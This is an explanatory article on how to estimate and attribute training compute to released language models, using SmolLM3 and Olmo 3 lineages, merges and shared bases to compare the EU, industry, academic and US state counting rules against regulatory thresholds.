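# Attributing compute to a released AI model through lineage and checkpoint records

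## What precedes a model's release, and what records it leaves

Compute attribution means establishing how much computation went into a particular AI model. These are mostly language models, programs that produce text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). A developer releases a model as a file of weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts to improve the predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish this total from a chip's speed, which is a rate. An NVIDIA A100 chip running at its peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

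The European Union uses training compute to identify models that need closer oversight, so the figure has legal consequences. But the released file doesn't record how many operations were used to train the model. Anyone who wants the figure has to reconstruct it from the project's records, and a project usually includes a good deal of training whose results are not in the file.

### From first experiments to released weights

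SmolLM3, a language model with three billion weights, makes a convenient example. The company Hugging Face released it in July 2025 and later described the false starts as well as the recipe.

The work began with ablations, experiments that remove or change one ingredient to measure its effect. To test architecture choices, the team typically trained a model of one billion weights on 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on one machine with eight H100 chips. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports more than a hundred ablations over the whole project. The larger model uses the findings from these ablations but none of their weights.

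A sweep is a set of runs that differ only in one setting, made to choose its best value. The team trained the three-billion-weight model on two large collections of web text mixed in five ratios, from 20/80 to 80/20, and chose equal parts. The released model does not descend from any of the five resulting sets of weights.

Each of these trainings is a run, which is one training process with a fixed configuration and its own identifier. At each step of a run, the program reads a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and changes the weights slightly to improve the prediction. A job is one allocation of machines by the cluster's scheduler, the software that shares out machines among users. One run can need many jobs, because when a machine fails, the job ends and the run resumes under a new job from its latest checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, usually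 together with the optimizer state, the running averages that the update rule needs to continue smoothly.

In a rollback, a training run returns to an earlier checkpoint, loses the steps taken since then, and has to redo them. Crashes force rollbacks, and engineers also choose them, for instance when the prediction error jumps and does not come back down. Either way, the weights revert to their earlier values, but the chips have already done the computation for the lost steps.

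The main SmolLM3 run used 384 H100 chips and had a target of about 11 trillion tokens. Within hours of launch, its speed dropped sharply because the shared storage was removing parts of the dataset during training. The team fixed that, but the drops continued because the program that fed text to the chips was building an index that grew with the planned length of the run. A replacement program stopped the drops but read long files in order, which made the error curve noisy, so the team reshuffled the data and launched again. Two days and roughly a trillion tokens later, tests showed the new model doing worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same point. The software had a bug in how it set the starting weights when it split the model across two chips. The team fixed the bug and started over, so those trillion or so tokens of training contributed nothing to the released weights. The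 next attempt ran for the rest of the month, with occasional restarts after machine failures.

Around the seven-trillion-token mark, the team made branches, which are runs that start from another run's checkpoint and continue separately. Each branch trained a copy of the weights for 50 billion tokens on a trial data mixture, leaving the original weights unchanged. One mixture was 60 percent MegaMath, a mathematics dataset, and 40 percent the existing blend. The next stage of the main run included MegaMath but did not use the weights from the trial.

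All of this belongs to pretraining, the long first phase on general text. A shorter phase, called mid-training, followed. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports that the team used 100 billion tokens to train the model to handle longer documents and about 140 billion tokens of worked reasoning examples. Post-training then turned the text predictor into an assistant through fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. The resulting model had lost some of its ability with long documents, which the team repaired with a merge. A merge computes a new set of weights from two or more existing sets, number by number, with hardly any computation and no training. The team averaged several checkpoints from the last stage and combined the result, at a weight of 0.9, with a mid-training checkpoint at 0.1. Hugging Face released the merged file.

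The final run is the run, or chain of runs, that produced the released weights. For SmolLM3, it stretches from the last launch to the checkpoints that went into the merge. Development compute is the compute the project used outside the final run, on ablations, sweeps, failed runs and discarded branches. It can be the larger share. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) puts it at 82 percent of the chip time for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

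### Two ways to estimate training compute

There are two standard estimates, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, set out both. The hardware-based estimate starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve. For language models it is usually between 20 and 60 percent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Developers often leave out peak speed and utilization and report only GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip reserved or used for one hour.

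The parameter-based estimate starts from the model:

training compute = 6 × N × D

The formula 6ND estimates training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of weights (parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. Predicting one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of six. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, N counts only the active ones. The formula leaves out the attention mechanism, whose computation grows with the length of the text, but this usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the formula with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count.

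For SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights and 11.2 trillion tokens of pretraining, the parameter-based estimate is 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Hugging Face reports 384 chips, 24 days and a planned utilization of about 30 percent. Multiplying these by the peak speed of an H100, close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, gives the other estimate, 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A gap of this size is ordinary, since among 23 models for which both estimates were possible, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

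Hugging Face's budget table lists the main run at 30 days, not 24, because it allows for downtime. Multiplying 30 days by the same 30 percent gives 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP, which wrongly counts idle hours as computing time.

The two estimates can differ when a run repeats steps. Suppose a run fails at step 10,900 and its latest checkpoint dates from step 10,000. At SmolLM3's batch size, the 900 lost steps amount to some 2.1 billion tokens, which the chips process twice. The hardware-based estimate counts both passes because the chips were busy for both. The parameter-based estimate also counts both if D comes from a log of every token processed. It counts the steps only once if D comes from the planned recipe, or from the step counter multiplied by the batch size, since the counter went back to 10,000 along with the weights. The abandoned launch creates the same discrepancy on a larger scale. Training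 three billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, equal to 9 percent of the parameter-based estimate above, and the figure of 11.2 trillion tokens excludes those tokens.

The hardware-based estimate also misses the repeats if someone calculates utilization afterwards by dividing the tokens in the finished recipe by the elapsed time. It is then only a rearrangement of the first estimate. It provides an independent check only when utilization was measured while the machines were running.

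In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model attempts problems and learns from the scored attempts. Generating the attempts also takes compute, which a count of 6 × N × D over the tokens the model learned from leaves out. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, generating them took most of the energy used in the post-training specific to that model.

### The lineage graph

A lineage graph is a diagram of checkpoints, datasets and runs in which arrows show what was made from what. A reader can trace a model's origins by following the arrows backwards from the released file. SmolLM3's released weights are a merge of the averaged checkpoints and the mid-training checkpoint, which both trace back to the same pretraining. The graph also includes the seven-trillion-token trials, but no path from the released file leads back to them or to the abandoned launch.

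Ancestral compute is the total compute of every training step whose result survives in the released weights. Each step is counted once, even if several paths lead back to it. For example, the paths that rejoin in SmolLM3's merge share the same pretraining, which would otherwise be counted twice.

A model's lineage can be tangled even in a well-documented project such as Olmo 3. Its reasoning variant, Think, and its conversational variant, Instruct, branch from a shared base, so the same pretraining steps are ancestors of both. For the 32-billion-weight version, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two parallel mid-training runs, each on 100 billion tokens, whose weights the team then merged. Both runs are therefore ancestors, though they could be mistaken for a sweep in which only the better run was kept. Fine-tuning did include a sweep, over four learning rates (the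 learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights), and the team then evaluated and merged checkpoints before confirming one. Which of the four runs are ancestors depends on which checkpoints went into that merge. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1 Think, so two public models share one line of descent.

Good enough records would settle which steps are ancestors of the released weights, because somebody either loaded a given checkpoint into the next run or did not. Deciding which other compute to count as the model's requires a rule, however complete the records are. The MegaMath trial, for example, contributed no weights to SmolLM3, but it helped the team choose what the model would learn from. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out discarded branches, arguing that they advance knowledge in general more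 than they advance one model. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a study of the speech model Moshi, reports both the "final compute" of the released version and the "total compute" of the whole project. Both choices are reasonable for different purposes. A regulator who wants a proxy for what a model can do has reason to count the compute that led to its weights, while someone measuring electricity use would also count failed runs.

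Training data written by other models is a borderline case between the two. The SmolLM3 team used Qwen3-32B, a larger model from Alibaba, to write some of the fine-tuning examples. In the graph, one arrow runs from Qwen3-32B to a dataset and another from the dataset to a run. But SmolLM3 contains none of Qwen's weights, so ancestral compute stops at the dataset. A rule is again needed to determine whether to add the compute used to write the examples, or even a share of the compute used to train Qwen.

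A developer and an auditor who agree on every link in a model's lineage can still report different compute totals if they use different rules for what to count. Even if they agree on the rule, they may lack the records to apply it.

### The records each stage leaves

Most projects leave five kinds of record. The term "experiment tracker" in the table below means software that stores the settings and measurements of each run.

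| Record | What produces it | What it contains | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | Every job, from ablations to post-training | Machines, start and end times, how the job ended | The cluster's operator: the developer or a cloud company |
| Tracker entry | Each run that engineers connect to the tracker | Run identifier, settings, prediction error and speed over time | The developer, or a company that hosts the tracker |
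| Checkpoint file | Training runs, at intervals; merges | Weights, often optimizer state and step number | The developer; the public, if released |
| Dataset manifest | Each new data mixture | Sources, proportions, token counts | The developer |
| Engineers' notes | Launches, crashes, rollbacks, choices of checkpoint | What went wrong, what the team did and why | The developer's staff |

No single record is enough to attribute compute to a released model. A scheduler log gives the chips and hours needed for the hardware-based estimate, but a job looks much the same in it whether its weights were used in a product or discarded. A checkpoint file holds the weights but normally doesn't list the jobs that produced them. The experiment tracker can connect the two if engineers entered the run and its identifier matches the one in the scheduler log. A rollback may appear only as a backward jump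 in the step counter, with the reason recorded in someone's notes. Cloud companies are the main outside source. They keep usage data for billing and can use it to estimate the most a customer could have computed, but they can't tell from billing data alone which model the work was for.

A set of records can be accurate but incomplete. If a developer ran twelve compute-intensive branches and hands over accurate entries for only ten, the graph drawn from those ten may still look complete. Open releases help by making records available for checking. The Olmo 3 team, for example, published its intermediate checkpoints, data mixtures and training logs. But publication cannot by itself prove that there were no other records.

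How much precision an auditor needs depends on how close a model is to a legal threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats what to estimate and how to estimate it as separate questions. The guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for counting as a general-purpose model and require providers to keep records of their estimation method, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). SmolLM3 is above the lower threshold and far below the higher one on every estimate given above, so the choice of method hardly matters for that purpose. It would matter a great deal for a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of ancestral compute and another 2 × 10²⁴ in discarded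 branches, which exceeds the higher threshold only if the branches count. If those branches were actually ancestors through an unrecorded merge, the model would exceed the threshold whether or not discarded branches count.

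## Which compute the reporting rules count

Two published rules for counting compute can give totals that differ by a factor of two for the same project. An industry body issued its rule in 2024. In 2025, the European Commission, a group of experts advising it, and three independent researchers each published another. California and New York have also put shorter definitions into law.

### The four rules

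*Measuring Training Compute*, a short brief from the Frontier Model Forum, a collaboration between major technology companies, has one of the narrowest rules. The Forum recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches of a model, because information from them is "not explicitly included in the final model". It also leaves out recomputation. To save memory, a training program can discard the intermediate results of its prediction and calculate them again when it needs them to work out how to change the weights. The Forum considers these extra operations a substitute for memory that does not make the model more capable. The formula 6ND already omits them.

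The Forum accepts any approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent. If several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, the developer only has to report the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. The brief does not mention synthetic data, meaning training data written by a model.

Erben and colleagues, the experts who advised the Commission, include compute by default but arrive at nearly the same total. They count all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's weights. In doubtful cases, they count compute if it either directly updates those weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

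The second question matters for systems that generate their own training material. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it. Counting only the weight updates would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. Erben and colleagues include the search because the positions it produces would lose much of their value for training a different model.

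For reusable synthetic data, the answer to both questions is no, so they recommend excluding the compute used to generate it. They also exclude data preprocessing, discarded branches and failed experiments. They acknowledge that their advice on synthetic data faces a difficulty, because recital 111, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

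Under Erben and colleagues' significance rule, operations that together use less than 20 percent of total training compute need no detailed tracking unless the regulator asks for it. The 20 percent figure comes from measurement error. The two standard estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is within a factor of √1.4, about 1.18, of each, which they round up to 20 percent. The reasoning is not entirely convincing, since measurement error can go in either direction and an exemption only lowers the total. The regulator can ask for tracking because small amounts of compute can have noticeable effects. One round of preference training for the open model Tülu 405B took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's training compute, and accompanied a rise in its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

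The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) depart from the experts' advice on synthetic data. Paragraph 118, in the annex, defines training compute in two ways. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, or when determining whether a model has systemic risk, it is the broader cumulative compute. One model can therefore have two correct figures, one to compare with the threshold of 10²³ FLOP and a larger one to compare with the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

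Paragraph 119 gives the general rule for cumulative compute: providers should account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Paragraph 120 adds the generation of private synthetic data, and paragraph 121 adds the training behind merged weights. Paragraph 122 then lists compute that providers need not include:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
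- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations
- compute that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans"
- training the parent model used in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
- recomputation to save memory

Under paragraph 123, providers may use any method that is, in their best judgment, accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, but they must document their assumptions. The margin exists because compute can be hard to estimate precisely, especially before training ends, so it does not allow providers to omit compute they know about.

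The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. The Commission may amend the guidelines, but it does not appear to have done so in 2026, and that page mentions no revision.

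*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, February 2025) proposes the broadest rule. It would count all the compute a developer uses to develop a model, even if the results never reached the final weights. If a developer trains several models and picks the best, the compute for all of them counts. So does the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation and to run most evaluations.

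There are two main exemptions. One covers models and datasets that the developer obtained free from others. It may need an exception for anything the same developer released within about six months before the project began. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished base model and exclude it from the count. The other exemption covers work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering abuse material out of the training data. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding safety techniques, because they are often hard to separate from techniques that make a model more capable.

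Casper and colleagues also want developers to produce an itemized report that an auditor can check, with a justification for every estimate and exemption. They would allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical, for example when a developer has used another company's closed model.

### Human lessons and discarded samples

The Commission's exclusion of "lessons learnt by humans" covers much of the compute used before a main training run. Its examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques and failed experiments in generating synthetic data whose results the developer discards. SmolLM3's ablations fit this description because they contributed findings but no weights.

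The exclusion applies only if the experiment contributed nothing but lessons. If the developer also loads one of the experiment's checkpoints into the final run, the compute used to produce that checkpoint counts. The compute used to generate private text in the experiment also counts if the final model trains on that text.

To check this, an auditor needs a complete list of what went into the final run: the checkpoint it started from, any checkpoints merged in later, and every dataset with its origin. An experiment qualifies for the exclusion if none of its outputs are on the list. The experiment's own records are less useful because they cannot rule out that someone loaded its checkpoint after the run ended, though they may show that someone marked the run as discarded.

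The words "by humans" make it unclear whether the exclusion covers lessons learned by software. Suppose a search program runs 50 short trials, compares the results and writes the best learning rate into the main run's configuration. Read literally, the exclusion does not apply, because no human learned the lesson. It would apply if an engineer had read the same results and typed in the same number. An auditor could tell the two cases apart only from a record of who or what changed the configuration. The annex does not address automated search, or AI agents that design and interpret experiments. Since the released model would be identical in both cases, the more sensible reading is that the Commission meant to exclude knowledge of any kind and to count only what passes into the model as weights or data, although the exclusion as written is limited to what humans learn.

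For private synthetic data, by contrast, the Commission also counts the compute used to generate material that never reached the model. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because it "was necessary to create the selected 10". At two operations per weight per token, a generating model with 70 billion weights uses 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to write 100 samples of 1,000 tokens each, and the 10 selected samples account for a tenth of that.

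An auditor therefore cannot check the count from the finished dataset alone. The auditor also needs logs showing which model each generation job used and how many tokens it produced, and a record linking the generated samples to the ones that passed the filter. If the developer bought the data, the seller may hold those logs, but paragraph 120 makes no exception for purchased data.

The auditor also has to know whether the dataset was publicly accessible, because a developer that publishes the dataset can leave the compute used to generate it out of the total. The annex does not make clear whether the developer must also publish the rejected samples.

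The annex also gives no test for telling rejected samples from failed experiments when a developer discards whole batches. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts, generates a batch of text with each and trains on one batch. All ten batches count if the developer was selecting among samples, but only one counts if the other nine were failed experiments. The computation and the resulting dataset are the same either way. A plan written before the jobs started would help an auditor decide, as would evidence that a single filter compared all ten batches.

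### Definitions in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

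New York's RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, as well as any model derived from a frontier model by distillation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Amendments removed the cost test and the distillation clause and adopted California's approach. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* likewise describes a count that includes the original training run and later work. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and enforcement begins on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

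In these summaries, both definitions start at the "original training run" and do not mention ablations, sweeps, abandoned launches, synthetic data or rollbacks. The natural reading would exclude all of these. It would also exclude discarded post-training branches, because the developer did not apply those changes to the model it released.

Without the distillation clause, a developer could train a very large teacher model and release a small student below the threshold. California's law would still apply to that developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law covers anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, and the teacher would count as one.

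### One project under the four rules

A hypothetical project shows how the rules differ. Its developer uses 2.1 million GPU-hours, which the table lists in thousands. An older in-house model generates the synthetic data, which the developer keeps private. Engineers read the results of the ablations and sweeps themselves. No weights from the abandoned run or the discarded branches reach the released model.

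| Item | Used | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablations | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Sweeps | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Abandoned main run | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Private synthetic data | 100 | 0 (not mentioned) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Successful pretraining, surviving steps | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Successful pretraining, steps lost to rollbacks | 50 | 0 to 50 | 0 to 50 | 0 to 50 | 50 |
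| Final post-training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Discarded post-training branches | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Total | 2,100 | 1,050 to 1,100 | 1,050 to 1,100 | 1,150 to 1,200 | 2,100 |

The 1,050 figure is the project's ancestral compute, which is half of all the compute the developer used. The Commission's column shows cumulative compute, for comparison with the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission's narrower definition, for the 10²³ threshold, leaves out the synthetic data and gives 1,050 to 1,100.

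Under the rule from Erben and colleagues, the developer could report even less, between 950 and 1,000. Post-training is about 9 percent of the counted total, so the developer could certify that it is below 20 percent and leave it untracked. The full figure of 2,100 assumes that the ablations served only this model and that none of the work was purely for reducing risk.

To compare these totals with a legal threshold, suppose the chips have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and run at 40 percent utilization. One GPU-hour is then 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the whole project comes to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the total is below the 10²⁵ threshold under every rule. If every item were five times larger, the total would be 7.6 to 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the two narrow rules and 8.3 to 8.6 × 10²⁴ under the Commission's. Only the project-wide total, 1.5 × 10²⁵, would exceed the threshold.

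The least certain entry in the Commission's column is the zero for discarded post-training branches. A developer might train several candidates, test them and release the best. The zero is right if the test results only informed the developer's choice. But the Commission could apply its reasoning about synthetic samples and count the rejected candidates because they were necessary to find the selected one. That would raise the total by 250, to between 1,400 and 1,450. For the project five times larger, the total would be 1.01 to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold.

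### Steps lost to rollbacks

None of the four rules mentions rollbacks. Casper and colleagues' wording still covers the training steps lost in a rollback, because the developer expended compute on them. The other three rules could be read as either including or excluding those steps.

An auditor applying the Forum's rule could treat the lost steps as a discarded version of the model and exclude them. But the Forum also lets developers multiply total chip-days by the chip's peak speed, which would include them. The Forum's exclusion of recomputation does not settle the question, because the Forum uses that word only for the memory-saving technique, not for redoing lost steps. In the invented project, the 50,000 lost GPU-hours are 4.5 percent of 1,100,000, so the developer could ignore them under the Forum's 5 percent allowance.

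Erben and colleagues count updates to the weights of "the final deployed model", which suggests leaving out the lost steps. But they also recommend counting the compute spent on the final training run, and they define D in the formula 6ND as the number of tokens processed. Both suggest counting the lost steps.

The Commission's definition can be read either way, but its formulas favor counting the rolled-back compute. The hardware-based formula uses the total duration of use. The other uses the number of passes "made during training", and the chips did make the passes that the rollback later undid. A cautious provider would therefore report 1,200, though the difference of 50 is well within the 30 percent margin.

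Large rollbacks are harder to deal with, because a rollback to step zero is an abandoned run, which all three of these rules exclude. Suppose a run fails 30 percent of the way through and the engineers return to a checkpoint from the 1 percent mark. The records show one run with a large rollback if the engineers keep the old run identifier, but a discarded branch and a fresh run if they assign a new one. The computation is the same either way, but an auditor who counts by identifier would get different totals.

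A rule could avoid this by counting only surviving steps, or by counting all the compute the main-run jobs used, including abandoned launches. Excluding synthetic data, the invented project's total would be 1,050 under the first approach and 1,250 under the second.

### The argument over scope

The main argument for narrow counting is that discarded branches leave nothing in the weights. Erben and colleagues compare insights from experiments to insights from earlier research, which also shape new models even though nobody counts the compute behind them.

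The way the Commission set its lower threshold also supports leaving out ablations. It based the 10²³ figure partly on eight existing models with estimates between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. It calculated these from each model's size and training tokens, or from the GPU-hours on its model card (the developer's summary sheet). These estimates cover training runs, so a developer who added its ablations would be comparing a whole project's compute with a threshold meant for runs. Regulators could correct for that by raising the threshold, and Casper and colleagues do call for regular updates.

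Casper and colleagues answer the main argument by pointing out that selection is part of how developers make a model. If a developer trains ten candidates and releases the best, the released model is likely to be better than a typical candidate, and the developer had to train the other nine to find it. The Commission accepts this reasoning for synthetic samples. The only apparent reason to count selection among samples but not among checkpoints is that recital 111 mentions synthetic data by name. Still, the project-wide count gives an hour spent on a rejected candidate the same weight as an hour spent training the released model, though the first probably adds less to that model.

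Cost is the other argument for narrow counting. Erben and colleagues expect verification to make monitoring more complex and expensive, partly because companies may document their internal estimates less thoroughly than a regulator would require. Casper and colleagues reply that developers can use reasonable estimates, as companies do when they report the fair value of assets.

A broad count is also simpler when a project has its own machines, because the scheduler's total is nearly the answer, while a narrow count requires finding out what became of each job's output. This advantage disappears when projects share a cluster or when one set of ablations informs several models. If the invented project's 300,000 GPU-hours of ablations had served two models, the developer could count them in full for both or split them. Casper and colleagues accept that basic research will remain a gray area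 and leave the treatment of closely related models to others.

They are especially concerned about gaming, because any exempt category gives developers a reason to move compute into it. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose published cost left out the training of a teacher model. Under the Commission's rule, the invented project's developer could lawfully shrink its compute total by publishing the synthetic data or by relying more on distillation from a large parent model.

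Relabeling is easier, since a developer could call the first weeks of a main run exploratory research. A defender of narrow counting can reply that the compute counts if a later run loaded the resulting checkpoint, whatever the developer called the work. This is a good reply to false labels if the records show which checkpoints each run loaded, but it does not help when a developer actually changes its method. Erben and colleagues concede that any definition gives developers an incentive to comply technically while defeating its purpose.

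A broad rule has the same weakness elsewhere, because a developer could attribute its ablations to general research or to another model, or claim that some post-training branches were purely for safety. The rule could also discourage useful work, because each ablation would bring the model closer to the threshold.

Itemized reports would be useful whichever rule a regulator chooses. If the invented project's developer reported the eight items in the table separately, the regulator could calculate all four totals and could change the rule later without asking for new records. The narrower rules do not require this much detail. Erben and colleagues want providers to keep details of the cluster, architecture, training time, utilization and estimation method, but do not ask for a list of discarded runs.

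## How to count branches, merged models and shared base models

Adding up the compute totals of a model's parents usually gives too high a figure, because the parents often share most of their training. An auditor avoids this by counting each training step only once.

Let r be a released checkpoint, and let c(s) be the compute that training step s used. Let A(r) be the set of steps from which a path of arrows in the lineage graph leads to r, passing through weights all the way. Then:

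ancestral compute of r = sum of c(s) over every step s in A(r)

Each step in the set counts once, even if several paths lead from it to r. Steps lost to a rollback are outside the set because no later step started from the weights they produced. A path cannot run through a dataset because a dataset contains no weights. In reinforcement learning, c(s) includes the compute used to generate the attempts that the step learned from.

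To calculate the sum, an auditor can trace the graph backwards from the released file, adding each step's compute the first time they reach it and marking the step so they don't count it again.

### Shared ancestors in Olmo 3

The 32-billion-weight versions of Olmo 3 Think and Instruct share their pretraining, their mid-training, their training on long documents and a round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples. Only then do they branch. Morrison and colleagues published the GPU-hours for each part:

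| GPU-hours | Think | Instruct | Sum of the two models | Each step counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared base | 1,120,912 | 1,120,912 | 2,241,824 | 1,120,912 |
| Own post-training | 96,561 | 7,128 | 103,689 | 103,689 |
| Total | 1,217,473 | 1,128,040 | 2,345,513 | 1,224,601 |

Each model's own total is correct. But if the team averaged Think and Instruct into a new model, its ancestral compute would be 1,224,601 GPU-hours, and adding the parents' totals would overstate it by 92 percent. For any merge of two parents, the correct figure is the sum of their totals minus the compute of the steps they share.

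Counting a shared base twice could change a model's legal status. If a base took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and each of two branches took another 2 × 10²³, a merge of the branches has 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of ancestral compute. Adding the parents' totals gives 1.24 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

The shared base also contains merges. Its two parallel mid-training runs took 14,549 and 14,509 GPU-hours, and both count in full, while the pretraining before them counts once. The reasoning fine-tuning consisted of four runs at different learning rates. Morrison and colleagues list two of them as going into the merge, so the other two are development compute. Ettinger and colleagues report 256 chips for 36 hours per run, so the two unused runs took about 18,400 GPU-hours.

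The error grows with the number of branches. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the previous generation, describes a 13-billion-weight model pretrained on 5 trillion tokens. The team then continued training from that base four separate times, three times for 100 billion tokens and once for 300 billion, and averaged the four resulting models. The report gives the total as 5.6 trillion tokens, which counts the base once. Adding up the totals for the four parents would give 20.6 trillion, because it would count the base four times.

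The GPU-hours for Olmo 3 only approximate the definition. Ettinger and colleagues say their pretraining times include crash resumptions, so the published hours probably include some lost steps. GPU-hours also overstate the computation in Think's reinforcement learning, where the training chips spent about 75 percent of the time waiting for new attempts.

### Merges and older weights

Under paragraph 121 of the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that merges or averages weights, or initializes a new model from existing weights, has to include the compute used to train those weights. The paragraph does not cover parent models that share a base. Counting the shared base once is the natural reading, because the Act's threshold concerns the compute used for training and the base was trained only once.

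Erben and colleagues explain how to count merged models in Annex 1 of their study. When a developer averages several checkpoints from one run, only the compute added between the checkpoints counts, so the total is the same as for ordinary training. When a developer merges models trained on different data from a shared base, the base's compute counts once and the compute for each model's separate training is added. Both rules agree with the formal definition.

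For what they call bootstrapped models, Erben and colleagues recommend something different. These are models that start from existing weights, including mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks. If a developer builds one from several existing models, they would count only the parent with the most compute. Suppose ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each become the experts in a new model, and 9 × 10²⁴ of each model's total comes from a common base. Before any further training, the three methods give:

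- 10²⁶ FLOP when adding the parents' totals
- 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP when counting each step once
- 10²⁵ FLOP when taking the largest parent

With a single parent, the largest parent is the only one, so the recommendation makes no difference to an ordinary restart from old weights.

Erben and colleagues defend the lower count on practical grounds. They argue that merged models mostly reuse abilities their parent models already had, and they worry that a full count would discourage merging, which adds less capability than the compute behind it would suggest. They concede that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. Neither Paragraph 121 nor the Frontier Model Forum, whose rule is otherwise narrow, makes an exception for merged models. If a developer combines independently trained models and trains the result further, the Forum treats it as one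 model and counts all the computation. It treats a chat model and a safety filter that were never trained together as two models.

One weakness of the formal definition is that it counts a parent's compute in full however little the parent contributed. One checkpoint in SmolLM3's merge had a weight of 0.1, and its training would still count in full at a weight of 0.001. Scaling each parent's compute by its weight in the merge would be worse. If the four continuations of the OLMo 2 model had equal weights, their 600 billion tokens would count as 150 billion, the average per branch, and a developer could add more branches without raising that average.

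### Variants and modified models

The Frontier Model Forum proposes that developers report only the best variant of each base model. Developers often make many post-trained versions, and the Forum argues that assessing all of them would be extremely expensive and add little information. Under the proposal, the developer may choose the best variant by public benchmarks, private benchmarks or its own overall judgment.

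For Olmo 3 32B, that would mean reporting either 1,217,473 or 1,128,040 GPU-hours. These figures differ by only 8 percent because the shared base accounts for most of both. The difference could be much larger if one variant had a long run of reinforcement learning, and the variant with the best scores may not be the one with the most compute. A regulator could fix this by also asking for the variant with the most ancestral compute.

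The Commission defines a single model more broadly. Under paragraph 23 of its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run, and everything the same provider later develops from that run belongs to the same model. Think and Instruct would therefore be one model. The guidelines contain no rule for totaling compute when a lifecycle splits, but 1,224,601 GPU-hours, which covers both branches, fits the wording best.

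When another company modifies the model, the one-third rule in paragraph 63 decides whether that company becomes a provider. The Commission set the limit as a share of the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. If an outside company had started from the shared Olmo 3 base and done Think's post-training, it would have used 8.6 percent of the base's GPU-hours. To pass one-third, it would have needed about 374,000 GPU-hours.

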